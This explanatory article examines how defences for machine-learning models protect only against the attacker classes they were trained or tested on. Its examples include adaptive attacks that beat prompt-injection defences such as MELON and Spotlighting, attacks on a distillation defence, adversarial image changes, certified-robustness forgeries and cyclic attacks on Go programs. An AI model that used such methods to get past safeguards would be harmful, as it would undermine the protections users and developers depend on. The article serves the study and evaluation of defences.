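# Safety guarantees that hold only against the attackers a method was trained on

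## What does it mean to be protected against a class of attackers?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, and people who try to make one fail often succeed. An attacker can make tiny changes to a photograph that cause an image classifier to put it in the wrong category. An attacker can also write a request that gets a language model to give help its developer wanted it to refuse (a jailbreak), or plant instructions in an email to divert a model that is managing someone's inbox (a prompt injection).

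Developers have several methods against such failures. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Unlearning removes some knowledge or ability from a trained model. Concept erasure alters a model's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer) so that nobody can read a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. In red-teaming, people or software search for inputs that make a system fail. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that the true answer wins.

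### The form of the claim

Technically the five have little in common. The assurances that people draw from them do share a form:

For every attacker A in a class C, the probability that A succeeds is at most δ.

C is the attacker class, a set of attackers defined by their access, methods and budget, and δ is a small number. Cryptographers define security in the same way. Pintore (2020), in *Introduction to Cryptology*, calls a scheme secure if any adversary running for time at most t breaks it with probability at most ε. In that definition, C contains every adversary that stays within the time limit.

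Both "succeeds" and "probability" need precise definitions. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, of getting through at least once in 500 independent attempts. Cryptographers therefore require δ to be "negligible". In *Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2005) requires that a break stay rare even after as many repetitions as anyone could feasibly carry out. Developers of defences for AI models mostly report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts or of targets on which an attack achieves its goal. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, such a rate is meaningful only under a defined threat model, which states assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources it has. Rates measured under different threat models cannot be compared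 directly.

Most problems with these guarantees come from C, the class of attackers. A claim can be true, even provably true, and still be useless because the actual attacker is not in C. An old example is the cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a secret table. There are 26! such tables, roughly 2⁸⁸, and Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* puts the minimum number of keys needed to resist a search through all of them at 2⁶⁰ or 2⁷⁰. The cipher is therefore safe against attackers who try one key after another. But puzzle solvers routinely break it by counting letters and guessing that the most common one stands for e. The textbook therefore treats a large key space as necessary but not sufficient for security.

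### Trained, tested and claimed classes

In discussions of AI defences, the letter C often stands for different sets of attackers. The trained class is the attackers that the developers optimised the defence against. The tested class is the attackers they ran when they evaluated it. The claimed class is the attackers a reader would take the published claim to cover, and it is usually much wider than the other two.

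The trained, tested and claimed classes of attacker can differ widely, as a defence called antidistillation sampling shows. Distillation means training a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", and a company that sells access to the teacher may want to stop its customers from doing this. Antidistillation sampling shifts the teacher's word choices toward ones that would harm a student's training, as estimated using a stand-in student. The trained class is therefore students that resemble the stand-in. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the tested class as a customer who sends each of 5,231 school maths problems once and trains on whatever text comes back. A lawyer or regulator who hears that a defence against distillation exists would take the claimed class to be every customer who might try to copy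 the model.

### Three ways to fall short

Even if every future attacker belongs to C, the claim can still be false, because the attack that the developers used in training and testing can miss the worst that members of C can do. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) named this gap in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. For an image classifier, let L be the average error when every image receives the most damaging change that the rules allow, and let L̂ be the average error when a particular attack program picks the change. L̂ can never exceed L. They call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that program, and it is large when harmful changes exist but the program fails to find them.

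They then attacked published defences with a stronger search, under the same limit on how much an image could be changed. The new search tried many slightly different versions of an image to work out which way to push it, so it did not depend on the model's own gradients (the slopes that most attack programs follow), which some defences had made useless. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% under its original evaluation to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. An adversarially trained model in the same comparison started lower, at 47%, but did not collapse. Those models are old, but the same pattern appeared in 2026, when Libon and colleagues attacked antidistillation sampling. Their attacker fell within the defence's own threat model and made no extra queries. It only cleaned up the collected text on its own machines before training, and the student model regained much of the accuracy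 that the defence had appeared to take away.

A defence can also meet its full guarantee over C and then face an attacker outside C. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) treats a threat model as a rule that assigns to each input the set of altered versions an attacker may submit. It compares the "source" threat model S, which the developer trains against, with the "target" threat model T, which describes the real attacker. If T lies inside S, low error against S guarantees low error against T. If T is strictly larger than S, the error against T is at least as high as the error against S and may be far higher. A later section covers the paper's bound on the difference.

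C can leave out quite ordinary attacks. Guarantees for image classifiers usually concern small changes to pixel values, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, note that these guarantees are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture. An attacker may also have acted earlier, by planting a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in the training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adversarial training may harden a classifier against altered inputs without detecting a backdoor. When Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and allowed the attacker twice as many queries as there were problems, the student almost fully recovered at the defence's three mildest settings. When they also let the attacker supply the first word of the teacher's answer,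 and allowed still more queries, the student nearly recovered at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate.

The defender also publishes first, and the attacker reads the paper. Goldreich treats this order as fundamental to cryptography, where the adversary acts after the design is complete and will try something the designer had not envisioned. Auguste Kerckhoffs had already applied the idea to military ciphers in the nineteenth century, when he asked that a cipher stay secure even if the enemy obtained the method, so that only the key had to be secret.

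Defences for language models have mostly not met that standard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence by someone who knows how it works. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The results for one of these defences, MELON, give a rough idea of how much knowing the design helps an attacker. MELON guards models that use tools such as email. It runs each task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the second run repeats a tool call from the first. An automated search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of the paper and code, so most of the attack's success here came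 from the search itself.

The problem of attackers adapting to a defence partly overlaps with the problems of a weak test and a narrow class. A proof that covers every attacker in C includes those who have read the paper, unless C rules out such knowledge, so it still holds after the defence becomes public. A test result becomes less reliable at that point, because most of the attackers tested were developed before anyone had a reason to beat this particular defence.

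### Proof, search and sample

The best support for a claim of this form is a proof that covers all of C. For image classifiers such a proof goes by the name of certificate: it shows that no attacker in a precisely defined class can succeed on a given input. One technique that Cullen and colleagues review, randomised smoothing, works as follows. The program adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Say the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning answer has probability at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂. Then no change to the image smaller than

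r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r comes to about 0.64. The unit is ordinary straight-line distance, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about three steps out of 255 for each value.

No attack within that radius can change the classifier's answer unless the sampling misjudged p₁ or p₂, which is unlikely. The certificate doesn't cover attacks outside the radius. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input would earn a certificate on all of them.

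A strong search over C, in which a program or a person looks for the worst attack the class allows, is weaker evidence than a proof. A successful attack puts a lower bound on the risk, but a failed search doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the usual view, that stronger attacks provide stronger evidence. Nasr and colleagues say more bluntly that an evaluation can at most fail to prove that the defence is broken.

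The weakest claim of protection covers only a sample of attacks, typically a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models. The defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep a model on its user's task. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for the ready-made attacks in a standard benchmark, but above 95% for an adaptive search against either defence. Results on a sample support claims only about similar attacks, and a real attacker has no reason to choose from that sample.

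This ranking assumes that C stays fixed, but in practice it rarely does. Proofs tend to cover small classes. A developer might reasonably give up a theorem about changes of three steps in 255 for an intensive search over everything a real attacker could do. Whether that is the right choice depends on who will attack, and neither the theorem nor the search shows who that will be.

### Two standards from outside machine learning

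Cryptographers use two broad standards, both with much wider classes of attackers. Under the information-theoretic standard, C contains every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power. The classic example is the one-time pad, which Claude Shannon proved secure in 1949. Sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, combine the two letter by letter, and never reuse the key, so they need as much key as they have text to send. For each possible message of the right length, exactly one key would produce the encrypted text an eavesdropper sees, and all keys are equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns nothing beyond the message's length, however much computing power they have. Even this class includes only attackers who see nothing but the encrypted text, so it excludes a thief who steals the key.

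Under the less demanding cryptographic standard, C contains every *efficient* attacker. "Efficient" usually means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some power of the key length. Goldreich argues that the only defensible assumptions about an adversary concern its computing ability, not its strategy. This kind of protection requires hard problems to exist, in particular one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is also unproved. Goldreich acknowledges that the justification for assuming they exist is the combined beliefs of hundreds or thousands of researchers. Katz and Lindell therefore ask that any unproved assumption be stated precisely and be as small as possible.

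Such beliefs can be wrong. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. The companies said the findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and which the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

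An attack on those newer standards, also found by an AI model, had appeared a few days earlier. It needs a quantum computer and, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. An attacker who needs that many operations is not in the class of efficient attackers, so the claim still holds, at least until someone finds a way to carry out the attack with far fewer.

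Both standards limit what an attacker can see or how much computation it can use, but not its choice of method. Defences for AI models usually cover only certain methods, such as small pixel changes or prompts of a known type. When a defence does hold because attacks need a lot of computation, the amount is seldom as large as cryptography requires. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

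### The five methods and their attackers

| Method | What it should protect | Who plays the attacker in training | An attacker left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Correct or safe output on inputs chosen to cause failure | A program that alters inputs within set limits, or a stock of known attacks | Someone who rotates the image, or who tampered with the training data |
| Unlearning | The absence of some knowledge or ability | Often nobody, only a set of texts or questions on the unwanted subject | Someone who trains the model further on a little data to bring the knowledge back |
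| Concept erasure | The secrecy of an attribute within the model's representations | A family of predictors that try to read the attribute, often linear ones | A more flexible predictor |
| Red-teaming | A system's behaviour, once developers have fixed what the testers found | Human testers or attack software | Someone with better access, or with a method no tester tried |
| Debate | The judge's verdict | The dishonest debater, often a copy of the honest one | A dishonest debater with a strategy that never came up in training |

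The rows differ in how explicitly they specify C, the class of attackers. Concept erasure includes the class in the definition of its goal, guardedness, which requires that no predictor in a named family can recover the attribute better than guessing from base rates. A reader can therefore at least look up which family was used. For unlearning, the important limit is the attacker's access. Someone who can only query a model is a much weaker attacker than someone who has its weights (the numbers set during training) and can train it further in a relearning attack.

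Debate fits the pattern less obviously because the attacker is a participant rather than an outsider. It is whichever of the two debaters argues for the false answer, and its target is the judge. Protection here corresponds to soundness, which means that a false claim has only a small probability of winning. C is the set of dishonest debaters, and it matters a good deal whether that set includes debaters more capable than the honest one or only equally capable ones.

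## Does robustness to one kind of image change extend to others?

For image classifiers, researchers can define the class of attackers exactly, as a set of permitted changes to a picture. They have also often tested defences against changes outside that set. Protection mostly does not extend to those changes, though there are partial exceptions, and some defences fail even against the changes they were meant to cover.

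### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

In ordinary training, a program adjusts a network's weights θ to make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average. Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

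min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images, δ is the attacker's change to the pixels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. If training could bring this quantity close to zero, hardly any image would have a change in S that fools the network. S therefore represents the trained class.

S is usually a "norm ball", which contains every change up to some size ε. The ℓ∞ ball allows each colour value to change by up to ε. The ℓ2 ball limits straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes), so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over all of them. The ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes.

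These balls overlap, but none of the usual ones contains the others. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ∞ ball of size 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by 8 steps out of 255. That change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 excludes it. The same ℓ2 ball lets the attacker change one value from 0 to 255, which the ℓ∞ ball excludes.

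Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so a program searches for it using projected gradient descent (PGD). The program starts at a random point in the ball and works out which direction raises the loss for each colour value. It moves every value a small step that way, pulls back any that have left the ball, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 in a ball of size 8. The outer half then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its correct label.

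Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which requires a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their experiments. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

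"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that a network robust to PGD would resist every attack that relies only on gradients. As evidence, it reports that restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for several images produced final losses that clustered tightly, with no outliers. The paper compares gradient-based attackers with the efficient attackers of cryptography. The comparison is fair with respect to method, but the paper's attackers must also keep the altered image within a fixed distance of the original, a limit that cryptographic attackers don't face.

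### Failures inside the ball

PGD takes a lot of computation because each extra step needs another gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes less, since it makes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM. It classified 85% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under a strong PGD attack, even though both methods use the same ball and so nominally train against the same class of changes. Seven-step PGD training in a similar set-up gave 50.69% accuracy under PGD attack.

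Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) had already explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can achieve a low loss on single-step attacks by resisting them, or by bending its loss surface sharply around each image so that the gradient points in a useless direction. Training rewards both equally. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, a single step reached 19% of the worst loss that a longer search could find for an ordinary network, but 7% for one trained on single-step attacks. The trained network made errors on 26.6% of images when the attack used its own gradients, and on 36.3% when the attacker computed the changes on a different, undefended network. An attacker normally does better with access to the target, so the reverse suggests that the network's gradients are misleading.

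The collapse can be abrupt. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy suddenly rose against FGSM, the training attack, and fell against PGD around the thirteenth pass through the training data, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen an improvement.

Wong and colleagues found that starting from a random point inside the ball mostly repairs single-step training. Accuracy under PGD was 44%, or 46% with a slightly longer step of 10/255. With a step of 16/255, which pushes every change to the edge of the ball, accuracy under PGD fell to zero again, although that network was more accurate on unaltered images than the 10/255 network.

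Weak tests can also hide failures of defences that involve no adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues broke one defence that used a second network to clean each image before it reached the classifier. Its developers had computed their attacks on the classifier alone and then passed the altered images through the cleaner. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the cleaner and classifier as a single network, which reduced accuracy to zero. Their adversarially trained network, by contrast, scored 51% under a search that used no gradients, slightly more than under PGD. The search fooled it on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. This supports the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, at least within the ball.

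*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD as the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness, alongside AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Measured robustness still depends on the choice of test. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed attacks on one set of networks and tested them on others. Adversarially trained targets kept 48% accuracy when the attacks came from ordinary networks, but only 13% when they came from other adversarially trained networks.

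### Failures outside the ball

The clearest figures on attacks outside the ball come from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), as reproduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). Three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design were each trained against one kind of attack and then tested against all three: an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255, an ℓ2 attack of radius 1, and a spatial attack, which moves parts of the picture slightly rather than recolouring pixels.

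| Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ2 attack | Under spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ℓ2 attack | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial distortion | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

The network trained against ℓ2 attacks keeps 47.8% accuracy under those attacks and 7.8% under spatial distortion, which is less than the 10% expected from random guessing. There is some transfer between the two norms, and it is lopsided. Training against ℓ2 attacks gives most of the protection against ℓ∞ attacks that direct training would give, but training against ℓ∞ attacks gives less than half of the protection against ℓ2. Between pixel changes and spatial changes there is next to none in either direction. (Perceptual adversarial training, which the 2020 paper proposed as a remedy, belongs to a later section.)

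The results in such a table depend on the attack sizes chosen, since almost any attack looks weak if it is small enough. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore varied the size as well as the type. They ran 32 attacks on a 100-class portion of ImageNet, using six or seven sizes of each of five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, changes to the coefficients that JPEG compression uses, and elastic distortion, which warps the picture. They trained networks against each type at a range of sizes, then tested them against the attacks.

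Training against the larger elastic distortions generally raised accuracy against large elastic distortions and lowered it against all four other types. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search found the worst elastic distortions, so the gain may be smaller than it looks, but this doubt does not apply to the losses. They also found, in line with the CIFAR-10 figures, that training against ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞ attacks slightly lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and raised it against everything else. A developer choosing one norm would therefore do better with ℓ2, even though ℓ∞ was the more common choice.

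### Why one robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some tasks no classifier resists two kinds of change at once. So when a classifier does poorly against an attack it wasn't trained on, the lack of training may not be the only reason.

Their task has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ of at least one half. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. When d is large, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all d can predict it well.

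An ℓ∞ attacker who may move each value by 2η can shift all the weak features until their means point to the wrong class, but can hardly affect the strong feature, x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but spreading that budget over the weak features has very little effect. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker but not the ℓ1 attacker, while one that relies on the sum of the weak features resists only the ℓ1 attacker.

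Every classifier has an error of at least one half when averaged over both attacks, and one that always gives the same answer achieves exactly one half. To see why, suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an input of class +1, and the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input of class −1. In both cases the strong feature now points to +1 with probability p₀, and the weak features point to −1. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so a classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. The same holds with the classes swapped. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts.

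Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their toy task is simpler than real photographs. On CIFAR-10 the conflict looks milder. The best networks trained against a single attack reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack (with a ball half the size used in the table above) and 66.2% under ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network on whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each image. Against an attacker who could choose either kind for each image, it scored 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached with no conflict. This was still far better than the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which scored 16.4% against the same attacker.

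Results were worse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that many people considered solved. Mądry and colleagues had trained a network against ℓ∞ attacks and reported that it also kept good accuracy under quite large ℓ2 changes. But when Tramèr and Boneh trained a network the same way and attacked it with methods that need no gradients, its accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 11.3%, at less than half the largest radius Mądry and colleagues had mentioned. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, and an ℓ∞ attacker can't push them over the threshold, but an ℓ2 attacker can by concentrating the change on a few pixels. Gradient-based attacks miss this because small changes have no effect. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together, it also learned to ignore values below a threshold,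 and it resisted only about half of the attacks.

Attackers can also combine two kinds of change in one image. A network trained on both ℓ∞ changes and rotations scored 65.7% on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who picked one or the other for each image. Its accuracy dropped to 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both. On MNIST, the same kind of attack lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Training had covered each kind of change but not the combination. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy much less, by about three points on CIFAR-10.

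### Training against several kinds at once, in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept trying to make networks resist several attack types at once, mostly by changing how training is divided among the types. The computation required by the original schemes grew in proportion to the number of types. Newer schemes fine-tune an existing network, picking one attack type at random for each batch of images or favouring the type the network currently resists least. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) nevertheless reports that networks trained from scratch often struggle to resist all types, that trade-offs between types remain, and that the computation required becomes a serious burden when there are many types.

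The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack on the list. It can't exceed the accuracy under the worst single attack. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, reports the best union accuracy so far for its set-up on CIFAR-10, at two combinations of attack sizes. Its list has ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, the same three norms that Tramèr and Boneh used on MNIST in 2019. A higher score is progress against those three attacks, but it doesn't measure how well the network classifies warped images.

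Some researchers doubt that longer lists of norms are the right direction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that adding a small bounded δ to an image cannot represent realistic variation in images. If so, even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would leave out most of the variation in real images, with or without an attacker.

### Certificates stop at the edge of the ball

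A proof of robustness does not depend on how thoroughly anyone searched for attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact radius for randomised smoothing, the noise-and-vote technique described earlier. In the earlier example (σ = 0.5, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1), the radius was 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The reasoning behind the formula shows why no attack inside the radius can work. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance s. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it and still overlaps the old cloud. The argument relies on only one fact about the underlying classifier, that it gave the winning answer on 90% of the old cloud. The worst classifier that fits this fact has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with all its other answers on the side the attacker is moving towards. For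 this classifier, the winning answer's share falls to Φ(1.28 − s/σ), which is 75% at a distance of 0.3, 50% at 0.64 and 24% at 1. The answer stands as long as its share is above one half, however the attacker chose the shift.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be enlarged without knowing more about the classifier. For any change longer than the radius, some classifier with the same voting probabilities would give a different answer. Without that further knowledge, the certified set is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

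On full-size photographs this ball is small. Their ImageNet classifiers were correct with a certificate of radius 0.5 on 49% of images, radius 1 on 37%, and radius 3 on 12%. A change of length 1 can move a thousand values by 8 steps each, on a scale of 255 steps. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, the same change moves each value by about two-thirds of a step, so slightly brightening the whole picture is enough to exceed radius 1.

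Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used that freedom to attack the certificates themselves. Their attacker knows the network and replaces the limit on the size of the change with three penalties, which keep the change smooth, keep the overall colour balance steady and make the red, green and blue changes similar. The resulting change looks like soft patches of light and shadow, and can be very large by any norm. The search continues after the classifier gives a wrong answer, so that the classifier gives the same wrong answer on hundreds of noisy copies, which makes the vote lopsided and the radius large.

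Ghiasi and colleagues' attack worked on almost every CIFAR-10 image they tried, and the attacked images often had larger certified radii than the natural ones. With σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the two averages were about equal at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30), but at higher levels the attacked images had clearly smaller radii, for example 0.38 against 0.61. They tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image to save computation, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

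None of this contradicts the theorem. Each certificate correctly guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer to every image within the certified radius of the image it received, but the attacker had started from a picture outside that radius. A system that accepted images with a large radius and sent the rest to a human would have let many of the CIFAR-10 forgeries through, because their certificates covered only images near the forgery and not the original picture, which is the one the user cares about.

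## Can repeated rounds of attack and defence close the gap?

When an attack from outside the trained class succeeds, a developer can add it to the class and train again. Adversarial training on images already does this on a small scale, searching for new changes to the images at every step, but only within a size limit set in advance. A more ambitious plan replaces the search with a second learning system that can use any strategy it finds. The developer trains this attacker until it beats the defender, trains the defender until it resists, and repeats both steps until no attack succeeds.

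### What game theory promises

Let u(a, d) be the probability that attack strategy a beats defence strategy d. The attacker wants this probability high, the defender wants it low, and either side may choose among its strategies at random. If both have finitely many strategies, the game has a value v, meaning that some random mixture of defences holds every attack to at most v, and some random mixture of attacks achieves at least v against every defence. Such a pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by switching. The equilibrium defence's guarantee therefore covers every attack strategy in the game, but it is weak if v is high.

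Double oracle methods can find an equilibrium without listing every strategy in advance. They keep a short list for each side and repeat three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each side, search all possible strategies for the best response to the other side's mixture.
3. Add these responses to the lists.

The procedure stops when neither side's best response does better than the strategies already on its list, and the mixtures are then an equilibrium of the full game. It always stops, because each round before that adds at least one new strategy and there are finitely many.

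Suppose both lists in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. Paper is the best response, so it joins the lists, followed by scissors. Once the lists contain all three, each side plays them equally often, and no other strategy does better. A developer who trained only against the latest opponent would instead cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever.

The stopping rule requires a true best response. A trained attacker is only the best that one training run found, and training often ends at a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves. If that attacker fails, a good attack may still exist, just as with the weak searches for pixel changes. Even with true best responses, the finite number of rounds needed could be more than anyone could run, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and far more strategies.

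### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Go programs learn by playing against themselves, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested how close real self-play comes to this ideal by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and with a few dozen visits, recent versions play better than any human.

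The attacker had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights or compute gradients. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass. It trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones.

In the resulting cyclic attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without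 a computer's help.

### Three defences in Go

Such a weakness should be easy to fix in Go, because the program plays far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and a novice can learn to avoid the trap in minutes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The known attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that attacker against the defended program, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence. With a slight variant of the old attack, its win rate rose to 92%.

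The gift attack exploits an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. When KataGo's developer added examples of the gift attack and of a newer cyclic attack to the training games, both mostly stopped working. Another round of fine-tuning then produced a cyclic attacker that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

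The second defence ran the full loop for nine rounds. In each round the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Games from all earlier rounds stayed in its training data, which probably helped it retain its defences against old attacks. The final defender beat every earlier attacker. With only 16 visits, the defenders still lost a significant share of games, but with 300 visits the final defender lost only about 3% of games to the attacker it had last trained against.

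Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. They started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack and could beat KataGo only when KataGo used a single visit. The new attacker learned a cyclic attack of its own and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. They also continued the loop by training a ninth attacker, which won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits.

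For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might evaluate large groups badly. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program, and a fine-tuned version won 78%.

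| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
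| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of whatever network the attacker started from. The last figure is so large because the transformer had a short training run. The fine-tuning alone took less compute than the defender had used.

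### Stuck attackers and partial gains

The nine rounds include a case of the local-optimum problem. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against defenders using 16 or more visits, so a developer who stopped after any of those rounds might have concluded that few attacks were left. But the ninth attacker beat all the earlier defenders, even when they searched heavily, so they had been vulnerable all along. Tseng and colleagues think the weak attackers most likely got stuck refining the first approach that somewhat worked, though two of them also had only brief training.

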